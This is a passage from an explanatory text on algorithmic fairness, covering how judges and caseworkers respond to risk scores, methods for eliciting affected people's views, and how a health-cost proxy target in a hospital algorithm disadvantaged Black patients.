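If the project goes ahead, the boundary should include at least one social element. For a pretrial tool, the obvious choice is the judge. The developers can write down their assumptions about when the judge sees the score, what else the judge knows, how freely the judge can depart from the score, and who takes the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

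The next step is to model how the judge responds, which needs only three quantities for each group g:

detention rate = r(1 − u) + (1 − r)v

Here r is the share of the group that the tool flags for detention, u is the share of flagged defendants whom judges release anyway, and v is the share of unflagged defendants whom judges detain anyway. For group B in the invented example, r is 0.30, u is 2/30 and v is 8/70, which gives a detention rate of 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.36. Equalising r across groups equalises detention only if u and v are also equal across groups or their differences cancel out. Developers can't learn u and v from past records, because judges in those records had no tool to override. Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot before full deployment.

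Last, the developers should state exactly what any fairness guarantee covers. For the invented tool, they could say that it flags equal shares of both groups at its current cut-off in this county, but that nobody has yet tested whether judges detain equal shares of both groups.

### What judges and caseworkers have done with scores

Practice can depart far from a forecast, as it did in Kentucky. The state's risk assessment tool gave each defendant up to 24 points for facts such as past convictions and missed hearings (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges saw only whether the result was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate among these defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by four, from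 63% to 67%.

The law did change judges' behaviour, though. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) measured how often judges set no money bail, which differs from how often defendants were released because some can pay bail. Judges already had the risk levels before the law, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the prediction. For defendants near the cut-off, the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to set no money bail. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad release from judges to the legislature. If so, a court that tested only the model would have missed the part of the system that changed decisions.

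An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also compared racial groups. If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

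This resembles the invented example, except that most of the gap came from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, the state as a whole would still have a racial gap, and checking judges one at a time wouldn't reveal it. This finding is less secure than the main result because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for rural counties. The 2025 version also leaves the racial comparison out of its abstract and conclusions.

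*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that judges in Virginia changed their sentences when the state introduced risk scores for sentencing, but relied on the tool less over time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, reports that Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice toward longer sentences for Black defendants and shorter ones for several other groups.

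The most rigorous evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where for 30 months between 2017 and 2019 researchers randomly varied whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. The tool turns nine facts about a defendant, including age and criminal history, into three risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that a separate formula combines the scores with factors such as the county's tolerance for risk, then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise. Judges who received the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' error rates did not differ significantly between the two arms of the 1,891-case trial. Judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without the recommendation, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a tool influences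 decisions.

Forbidding overrides would restore the guarantee on paper, but people sometimes override a score for good reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts it lacked. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, but hotline workers using their own judgment narrowed it to 9%. Leaving the final decision to a person seems to have reduced a racial gap in Pennsylvania and widened one in Kentucky.

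### The admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, and admissions officers had more applications to read with less information about each. To help the officers decide where to focus, the university gave them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on this score.

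The researchers wanted to know whether an applicant's outcome depended on which model produced the score. They built two models with the same method and features, training one on the 2020–21 cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. The two were about equally accurate overall, but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who didn't know which model it came from. This design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants than the best available model would give.

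Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect also didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened, as it should have if officers had been relying on the score.

The result is weaker than it first appears because so few applicants got in. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points, which Lee and colleagues reasonably treat as ruling out a large effect. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would raise their chance of admission by roughly a quarter, which would probably matter to an applicant.

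The experiment also can't show why the scores made so little difference. Officers may have mostly ignored them, or may have used them but discounted small differences. Officers admitted applicants with high scores more often, but the models had learned to predict admission from much of the same information officers used, so this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores. Every applicant had a score, so the study can't estimate the effect of introducing scores. Both models had the same target, past admissions decisions, so the study provides little evidence about whether officers would have noticed a model with the wrong target.

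Lee and colleagues caution that the result comes from experienced staff who had wide discretion and received the score only as a rough guide. People may respond very differently where a score triggers an action or staff are under pressure to comply. An institution therefore can't safely take its estimates of u and v from someone else's study.

### Where to stop

No boundary can include everything. Judges respond to elections, elections are influenced by the news, and a model that covered all of it would be useless. Selbst and colleagues agree that including the whole network would destroy the benefits of abstraction. But they argue that a boundary around one technical and one social element is still manageable and gives better results than a boundary around the model alone, provided the developers say which parts they included.

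That minimum doesn't specify which social element to include. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018. A judge set his bail at $7,500, which he couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Developers who included the judge but nothing after the bail decision would count him as treated the same as a defendant who paid the same bail that afternoon. A better rule would be to widen the boundary until it includes what finally happens to the person.

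A second objection is that a tool built around one court's habits won't work in another, so developers lose the savings from reuse. Selbst and colleagues accept this loss because they think portable code labeled "fair" encourages people to adopt it where nobody has checked it. Developers can still reuse the training software, but they have to examine each new setting. This could be expensive, since the Dane County trial took 30 months. A small county might also have too few cases to measure overrides for each group.

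Refusing to build a tool can also harm people, because the existing system may be worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which an algorithm making pretrial release decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. But the simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, and Kentucky's forecast of 37 points also assumed that judges would comply. Leaving judges out of the system being modeled can make a tool look more beneficial, as well as fairer, than it is.

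Later researchers have mostly applied the traps to new areas. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that studies of how much accuracy a model must give up to be fair fall into the framing trap themselves. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to AI safety and to autonomous systems with human supervisors. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) is more open to formal measures and allows that one could be adequate, depending on the state of the overall system.

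There is little evidence so far on whether teams that work through the traps build fairer systems. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has published a version for its own projects, Nolan's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, which turns each trap into questions. For the framing trap, the questions are whether the outcome variables are proxies for what the team really wants, and what evidence of bias in them already exists. Both are worth asking, but they concern the data, so a team could answer them well without discussing who will act on the score.

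## Asking the people affected what the question should be

Judges, caseworkers and defendants who are part of a system know things about it that its designers don't. Stakeholder elicitation uses structured methods to gather that knowledge from affected people, front-line staff and managers before anyone specifies a model. These methods range from simple interviews to more demanding simulations that a group builds together.

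Some of this knowledge is about causes that databases don't record. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied an American county that ranks homeless people for scarce housing, partly by how often it expects them to need an emergency room. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week for two years, then stops after moving out into a tent. That person's health has probably got worse, but the change looks like a recovery in the county's records. Collecting more of the same records wouldn't correct the mistake.

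Designers can also miss harms that are obvious to people who have dealt with the institution. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee et al., 2022) includes the account of a mother who called a domestic violence hotline for help. The call led to an investigation, and the child welfare agency removed her child. Another parent said that communities hide their struggles for fear of this. A model that counts the use of public services as a sign of risk would give families another reason to hide their struggles.

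Asking the people affected can reveal that they disagree about the goal, or that they would rather have no model. In St. Paul, Minnesota, affected parents and teachers organised against and blocked an algorithm for assessing which children might enter the juvenile justice system. Developers caught in the solutionism trap would be unlikely to consider having no model on their own.

### Asking before developers choose a target

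Once developers have chosen a target, they collect labels for it, then train and test the model on them. Changing the target after that would mean discarding this work, and Kuo and colleagues warn that developers at this stage may accept only small changes. A community advocate told Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, for *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), that agencies can easily put off consultation until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created."

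Kawakami and colleagues also heard from an analyst whose managers wanted a model to find fraud among people nobody suspected. The analyst later realised that the model would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. The agency's investigators could probably have told the managers this before anyone looked at data.

In a toolkit, the research institute Data & Society (2026) suggests consulting residents when an agency issues a request for information and is still asking suppliers what they could offer. The agency can then compare possible systems with what residents expect and fear.

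People find it hard to comment on a system they can't picture, which is a drawback of asking this early. Kuo and colleagues asked their broadest question, about what problem the county should be solving, at the end of each session, once participants understood how the existing system worked. They suggest that an agency that hasn't built a system yet could show people a proposed design.

### Drawing the causes as a group

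Every choice of target depends on a theory about causes, which developers seldom write down. For example, a hospital that uses past spending to find its sickest patients assumes that sicker people have always spent more. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue that managers and analysts base such theories on their own experience, which may be nothing like that of the people affected. Martin and colleagues think Black patients who had struggled to get care would probably have noticed that the hospital's assumption was wrong, though nobody can now test that.

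The proposed remedy is for the people affected to help develop the theory of what causes the problem. System dynamics is a way of modelling problems in which effects feed back on their causes over time. It uses diagrams first, then a computer simulation. In the community-based version, people who live with the problem, especially those most likely to suffer from a bad decision, work alongside policymakers and the product staff who would normally do this work alone. The group defines the problem, diagrams its causes and decides which changes to try. Facilitators also teach participants to build these models, so that they can challenge the result as well as contribute to it.

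The group starts with a causal loop diagram. Participants write down the quantities that matter and draw an arrow wherever they think one affects another. A plus sign means that the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Martin and colleagues use lending as their example:

average credit score →(+) loans received →(+) borrowers →(+) payments made →(+) average credit score

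This loop is reinforcing because a group with higher scores gets more loans, makes more payments and so raises its scores further. More borrowers also means more defaults, which lower the average score. This second loop is balancing because it works against the original change.

Next, the group works out what accumulates. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. In the lending example, borrowers are a stock. People who receive loans flow in, and people who pay off their loans or default flow out. A cloud at each end of the diagram marks where the model stops, so anyone who defaults leaves through a cloud and has no further effect. A resident might object that people who default still need money, borrow it somewhere more expensive and later apply again with a worse score. The group could then replace that cloud with a flow from people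 who default back to new applicants.

A simulation shows where the loops lead. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay equally reliably, but group A starts with an average score of 620 and group B with 580, because lenders used to avoid group B's neighbourhoods. Let S be a group's average score and L the share of its members who get a loan each year, with L = (S − 500)/200. Borrowers gain 10 points a year on average, even after counting defaults. Everyone else loses 10 points as their credit records go stale. Each year, then,

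change in S = 10L − 10(1 − L) = 20L − 10

| Invented figures | Group A score | Group B score | Group A getting loans | Group B getting loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 620 | 580 | 60% | 40% |
| After 5 years | 632 | 568 | 66% | 34% |
| After 10 years | 652 | 548 | 76% | 24% |

The gap grows from 40 points to 104, although group B's borrowers are as reliable as before. If people without loans kept their scores instead of losing points, the gap would still grow, but only to 65. The group now knows it should check how scoring companies treat people who haven't borrowed recently.

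The diagram also changes the prediction task. A developer who had only the records from year ten might treat a low score as a sign that someone won't repay. The group knows that a low score partly reflects past lending, so it could ask which applicants the lender now rejects would repay a loan. That question covers all applicants instead of only past borrowers, and answering it takes different data, such as rent payments or the results of small trial loans. The group might also conclude that the lender should change how it treats stale records instead of building a new model.

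Participants can be wrong about causes too, and a group could draw a persuasive but incorrect diagram. The method at least makes each assumption visible enough to test. Martin and colleagues cite earlier uses in maternal health, food supply and mental health, but they don't report any predictive model built this way.

### Comics, workshops and lists of questions

System dynamics asks participants to learn a modelling technique. Other methods ask less of them and produce different things.

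| Study | Participants | Format | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 12 people who were or had been homeless, 5 service providers, 4 county workers | One-to-one sessions averaging 108 minutes | Criticism of an existing system, part by part |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 35 people, mostly parents affected by the child welfare system and caseworkers | Seven online workshops of about 90 minutes | Ideas for changing or replacing prediction |
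| Kawakami and colleagues | 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 front-line workers, 11 community advocates | 25 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes | 132 questions to discuss before approving a project |

Kuo and colleagues used eight short comics, one for each part of the housing system's design, from the choice of data to the handling of feedback. Each comic presented a decision the county had faced and left a panel blank for the participant's answer. The researcher shared a few anonymous answers from earlier participants before revealing what the county had done. Sharing these answers let homeless people respond to county workers' views without arguing with them in person. The pictures helped people who had difficulty reading, and the main character gave participants someone else to talk about when a subject was painful.

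Stapleton and colleagues wanted to know whether child welfare agencies should use predictive models at all. They held workshops, two of them for parents only. After a ten-minute explanation of how the models work, they asked participants what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve and what was good and bad about prediction. Each participant then wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies.

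The guidebook's participants suggested questions that a public agency should discuss before it builds or buys a tool, then commented on earlier participants' questions. Fifty-two of the 132 questions concern goals and intended use, while only 18 concern data and modelling. For one of the 132 questions, staff imagine that the tool performs perfectly on its chosen outcome, then say what problems this might cause elsewhere. An agency using the guidebook would hold a workshop, write down its recommendation and the main arguments against it, and publish both for comment.

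### What participants wanted changed

The county's housing algorithm predicts three things that might happen to someone who stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10. A service provider noted that events such as hospital stays are expensive, and thought the county might be measuring costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. A formerly homeless participant thought the algorithm favoured people who cause trouble for others over those "suffering internally."

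Some participants rejected ranking people for housing, since everyone needs it. They wanted the county to provide more homes, or to help people as soon as they became homeless. People who have just become homeless have few records, so the county would need a different way to find them. One provider said that a young woman newly alone on the street could be in much more danger than someone who had lived there for years, yet the algorithm would give her a score near the bottom. Others wanted the county to use its data to connect people with services, or to save them from repeating the same painful history at every office.

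In the child welfare workshops, several participants wanted to use the models to evaluate the agencies instead of families. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that if a family has six past cases, the agency has failed to help it six times. On this view, the records are better evidence about the agency than about the parents, and would be better suited to evaluating caseworkers and services. Two participants suggested a tool for teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse. It would advise them when to contact a support service instead of the agency.

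Many participants were more comfortable with using predictions to offer families help, as Allegheny County does with Hello Baby. But some worried that even an offer of help would bring families into more contact with people required to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and that a high score would carry a stigma. Saxena and colleagues rated Hello Baby favourably, assuming that families could ignore an offer they didn't need. These worries complicate that rating, because some families who need help may not feel safe accepting it.

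Workers and parents also suggested changes that needed little or no technology, including smaller caseloads, better training, decisions by teams, and giving the money directly to families. Allegheny County paid the developers of its child welfare model more than $1 million, according to a source that Stapleton and colleagues cite.

Developers need to separate the factual claims in these comments from the choices about purpose. A county could check whether people visit emergency rooms less once they move into tents, and one worker's impression isn't enough to settle it. Putting suffering ahead of public cost is a choice about purpose, so data can't prove the participants wrong, although other people may disagree with them.

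### When people want incompatible things

Participants often disagreed. A service provider asked how the housing algorithm could be fair without considering race, given how much discrimination Black people face. A homeless participant who identified as African American thought race shouldn't matter because "everybody has their battles." In one child welfare workshop, all four participants worked in the field and wanted to abolish the existing system. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead. Two of the four workshop participants would have kept the predictive tools, while one parent would have abolished the tools but kept the system.

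Voting is one way to reach a decision despite such disagreements. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a service that carries donated food to organisations that distribute it. The service had to balance efficiency against fairness, for instance when the neediest recipient was a long drive away. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each helped build a small model of their own priorities. Whenever a donation arrived, these models voted on their behalf.

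In an invented example, three models each rank three possible recipients. Each model gives two points to the recipient it ranks first, one to the second and none to the third. This voting rule is called a Borda count.

| Invented figures | Volunteer's model | Recipient's model | Donor's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North pantry (nearest) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| South kitchen (longest wait) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
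| East shelter (poorest area) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each recipient is somebody's first choice, but the South kitchen wins because nobody ranks it last. If the volunteer's vote counted four times, perhaps because volunteers do the driving, the North pantry would win by eight points to seven. Someone therefore has to decide how much each group's votes should count, and the groups can have the same disagreement about that.

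*WeBuildAI* reports that this process improved how the algorithm distributed donations, made the procedure fairer, and exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff had been making decisions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one food charity. The participants all wanted to get donated food to people who needed it, so they had more in common than parents and child welfare agencies do.

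People's priorities can also change while researchers are recording them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a project on allocating resources in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of options. Some at first cared mainly about how close the resources were to them, but the comparisons made them think about poverty and other people's needs. By the end, many had very different priorities. This shift may be a good reason to ask people to compare options, but a model trained on their early answers would reflect views they no longer hold.

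People can also vote only on the options they are given. In the invented example, nobody can vote to buy another van. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) criticizes San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank schools, for the same reason. The rankings give little information about what families value or need, and families have no say over matters such as whether siblings should have priority, even though the process looks democratic. The paper recommends that the community discuss the system's design, including which factors families get to weigh.

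Discussion won't always produce agreement. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) proposes that designers working on contentious policies include several publics with different views and let them deliberate with one another. Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require consensus before a project could proceed. Their participants thought this impractical, so they instead ask agencies in the guidebook to record the strongest objections and say how they will respond. Voting seems better suited to a repeated decision whose purpose people already accept, such as where to send the next van of food. When people disagree about the purpose, a written record of the objections is more useful because it shows whose view the agency overruled.

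### Who takes part and who can refuse

None of these groups is a representative sample. Kuo and colleagues recruited homeless people through county workers and service providers who already knew them, so they were unlikely to reach people who avoid services altogether. Stapleton and colleagues found 13 participants through an organisation for parents affected by the child welfare system, and they spoke to few people who had been in foster care. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question about current predictive models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral, but we can't infer from these answers what parents in general think.

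A small sample is less of a limitation when the aim is to discover problems. One worker who knows about the tent can reveal a cause the model leaves out, and developers can then look for it in a larger group. But it would be a mistake to use the same 21 people to estimate how common the problem is, or to claim that "the community" had approved a design. An agency leader told Kawakami and colleagues that staff used to say the community was informing their work, until they realised the people informing it weren't necessarily the ones their decisions affected.

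Taking part also takes time. Kuo and colleagues paid each participant $60, about $33 an hour at the average session length, and community advocates told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies should also pay participants. Front-line workers are short of time too. One suggested making attendance compulsory, since busy colleagues would skip a voluntary meeting and those who came might not be typical. The same worker thought some colleagues would speak more freely if they first met without their managers and then presented their concerns in writing.

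Paying people to take part doesn't ensure that anyone uses their answers. The county with the housing algorithm had held forums and focus groups before introducing it, but workers and providers told Kuo and colleagues that they had heard nothing afterwards. They had been able to suggest new questions for the previous questionnaire at least once a year. Some county staff doubted that people without technical training could say anything useful about the algorithm, and workers who used it every day didn't know how it calculated the scores.

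Information can also get lost within a project team. On the resource allocation project described in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, user researchers did most of the talking with participants, and someone who worked on the algorithm said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." Black and colleagues found a similar division in research, where specialists in human-computer interaction do most of the work of identifying problems in how teams build models, and algorithmic fairness researchers do most of the work of fixing them.

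The hardest objection to answer is that participants usually can't stop a project. Stapleton and colleagues discuss this using Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, a 1969 scale that runs from manipulation, through token forms such as consultation, to citizen control. Because they worked independently of any agency, they could ask whether the models should exist, a question earlier child welfare studies had not asked. But they concede that agencies have no reason to listen to them. Researchers who work with an agency have more influence over the design, but the agency may have already decided to use a model.

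An agency could deal with part of this problem by agreeing in advance what would make it stop. The guidebook starts with the question of whether to proceed, but it leaves the decision with the agency and, in its current form, is meant for discussions among staff. The parents and teachers in St. Paul had to organise their own opposition, but local law can give outsiders more power. Stapleton and colleagues cite model legislation from the American Civil Liberties Union that would require elected representatives to approve a government's surveillance technology, and they think it could also cover predictive models.

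### Following a system after launch

There is little evidence that elicitation leads to better outcomes for the people a model affects. Kuo and colleagues report that some service providers contacted the county after the study to press for improvements, but not whether the algorithm changed. Stapleton and colleagues end with proposals. The agencies that helped write the guidebook planned to pilot it, but Kawakami and colleagues say its effectiveness in practice still needs study. WeBuildAI comes closest to a test, but it measured how an algorithm distributed donations, not whether people ate better.

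Governments are encouraging participation anyway. For example, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation and Engagement* gives city agencies preliminary guidance on involving the public in their AI work. Agencies that consult people could record which harms participants predict and check later whether those harms occurred.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect that evidence. People affected by a system would report bad experiences to its operator, to a customer such as a hospital, or to an outside body. That organisation would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The proposal is based on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which prompts further investigation when reports of a particular problem rise above their usual level.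 For example, a non-profit group could gather complaints from a bank's loan applicants and find that the bank was rejecting financially healthy Black applicants unusually often.

Such reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about, but they arrive after the harm, and people who distrust an institution may not send them. Dai and colleagues know of no reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

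## Choosing what to predict

Once an institution has stated its decision and heard from the people it affects, its developers still have to choose a target variable. Research on how this choice creates disparities goes back at least to *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 law article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) lists the causes researchers have identified. These causes fall under the three that Passi and Barocas distinguish: a quality may be less common in one group, recorded less well for that group, or harder to predict for it.

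A firm that looks for ten years of unbroken employment will hire fewer mothers, even if its records are perfect. Police records miss more drug offences in neighbourhoods that officers rarely patrol. If a lender has little data on recent immigrants, its model will give most of them middling scores, so few will clear a high cut-off even if they repay as reliably as anyone else.

These causes call for different responses. If a quality is unevenly distributed, the firm has to decide whether the job requires it. If the quality is badly measured, the firm needs better records or another target. If it is hard to predict, the firm needs more informative features or a target that gives less weight to certainty. An algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care is a well-documented case of bad measurement, while research on American tax audits shows the effects of uneven distribution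 and of predictability.

### How a proxy raises the bar for one group

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to its sickest patients and uses next year's cost as a proxy for need. Let N be a patient's need, expressed as what their care would cost if they got all the care they needed. Let a be the share of that care they actually get, which depends on their group. Their cost is then

C = a × N

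Suppose a is 1 for group A and 0.8 for group B, whose members find it harder to take time off work or reach a clinic. The model predicts cost perfectly, and the hospital admits everyone whose predicted cost is above a cut-off τ. A patient in group A is admitted if N > τ. A patient in group B is admitted if 0.8N > τ, or N > 1.25τ, so members of group B have to be 25% sicker to get the same help.

The effect on admissions can be much larger than 25%. In the invented example below, five patients in each group have the same needs, and the cut-off is $10,000.

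| Need | Cost in group A | Admitted? | Cost in group B | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | $9,000 | No | $7,200 | No |
| $10,500 | $10,500 | Yes | $8,400 | No |
| $11,500 | $11,500 | Yes | $9,200 | No |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,600 | No |
| $14,000 | $14,000 | Yes | $11,200 | Yes |

Group B gets 20% less care than it needs but 75% fewer places than group A, because several of its patients have needs only a little above the cut-off. The model is also perfectly calibrated on cost. Patients with a score of $11,200 go on to cost $11,200 in both groups, but their need is $11,200 in group A and $14,000 in group B.

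Leaving people's group out of the model's data doesn't solve the problem, because last year's spending already reflects how much care each person could get. Better predictions can even make it worse. A crude model that used only complete and accurate diagnoses would give two equally sick people the same score, whatever their group. If the developers then added past spending, the model would predict cost more accurately but treat group B worse.

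### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial algorithm (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

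Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had data on one algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and on patients' later health. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

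At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. Based on earlier medical research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

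The algorithm was designed to predict total medical spending, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Black patients cost $8,442 on average, so spending on them was roughly 82% of what it would have been for equally ill white patients, which makes the 0.8 in the derivation realistic.

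Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and problems between Black patients and the health system, including distrust and doctors' prejudice. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

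Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward. Their share was higher because they were sicker, but their illnesses warranted an even higher one. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

To estimate how far short the algorithm fell, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model could know in advance, so the second figure doesn't show what a hospital could achieve with a better target.

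In a separate experiment that gives a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

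| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost lowered the share of total cost captured by 4.4 percentage points and almost doubled the share of Black patients. A hospital that looked only at the first three columns might think the choice of target hardly mattered.

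Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the study understates the disparity, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep some of that disparity.

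### The case for cost, and the developer's response

Predicting cost was a common choice. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost is also easier to measure than health, because insurers record every bill in a standard form, whereas health has many aspects and no single measure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the costliest patients might have the most to gain.

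Saving money is a weaker reason to predict total cost than it seems. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents health crises that put people in hospital, and raises spending on things like primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money this way would have had better reason to predict avoidable cost, which also selected more Black patients.

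The developer also had data on illness, so it didn't have to use cost just because billing data were available. After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The company found that its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It could only have calculated this if it already had data on those patients' illnesses.

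The company and the researchers then replaced cost as the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on the company's data, and in 2019 the improved version was still a goal for a future release, so the figure doesn't measure what happened to patients.

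Watson-Daniels and colleagues have since examined such indexes more closely, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained a model for each of the three targets, put the predictions on a common scale and searched for the weighted average that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The best weights were 5% on total cost, 0% on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic illness. The resulting index still captured a reasonable share of costs and illnesses.

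Their results support the original finding. Across the models, the top 3%'s share of each outcome mostly varied by less than five percentage points, while the share of Black patients varied by more than ten. But the best index was almost the same as predicting chronic illness alone, so the hospital could have got most of the benefit without a complicated search.

### Whether people underpaid tax, or by how much

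The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, can audit only a small fraction of tax returns, and since the 1970s it has used models to help choose them. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues studied how what a model is trained to predict affects which income groups the IRS audits. "Vertical equity" is a public finance term for treating people differently, as appropriate, when their circumstances differ. Standard fairness measures mostly concern treating similar people alike.

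Rich taxpayers are more likely to underpay, and underpay by more, yet from 2011 to 2014 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any higher-income tenth of the population. To find out how models might affect this, the researchers used about 71,900 audits that the IRS had carried out on a random sample of taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audit records would have been unrepresentative, because they cover only people the IRS already suspected.

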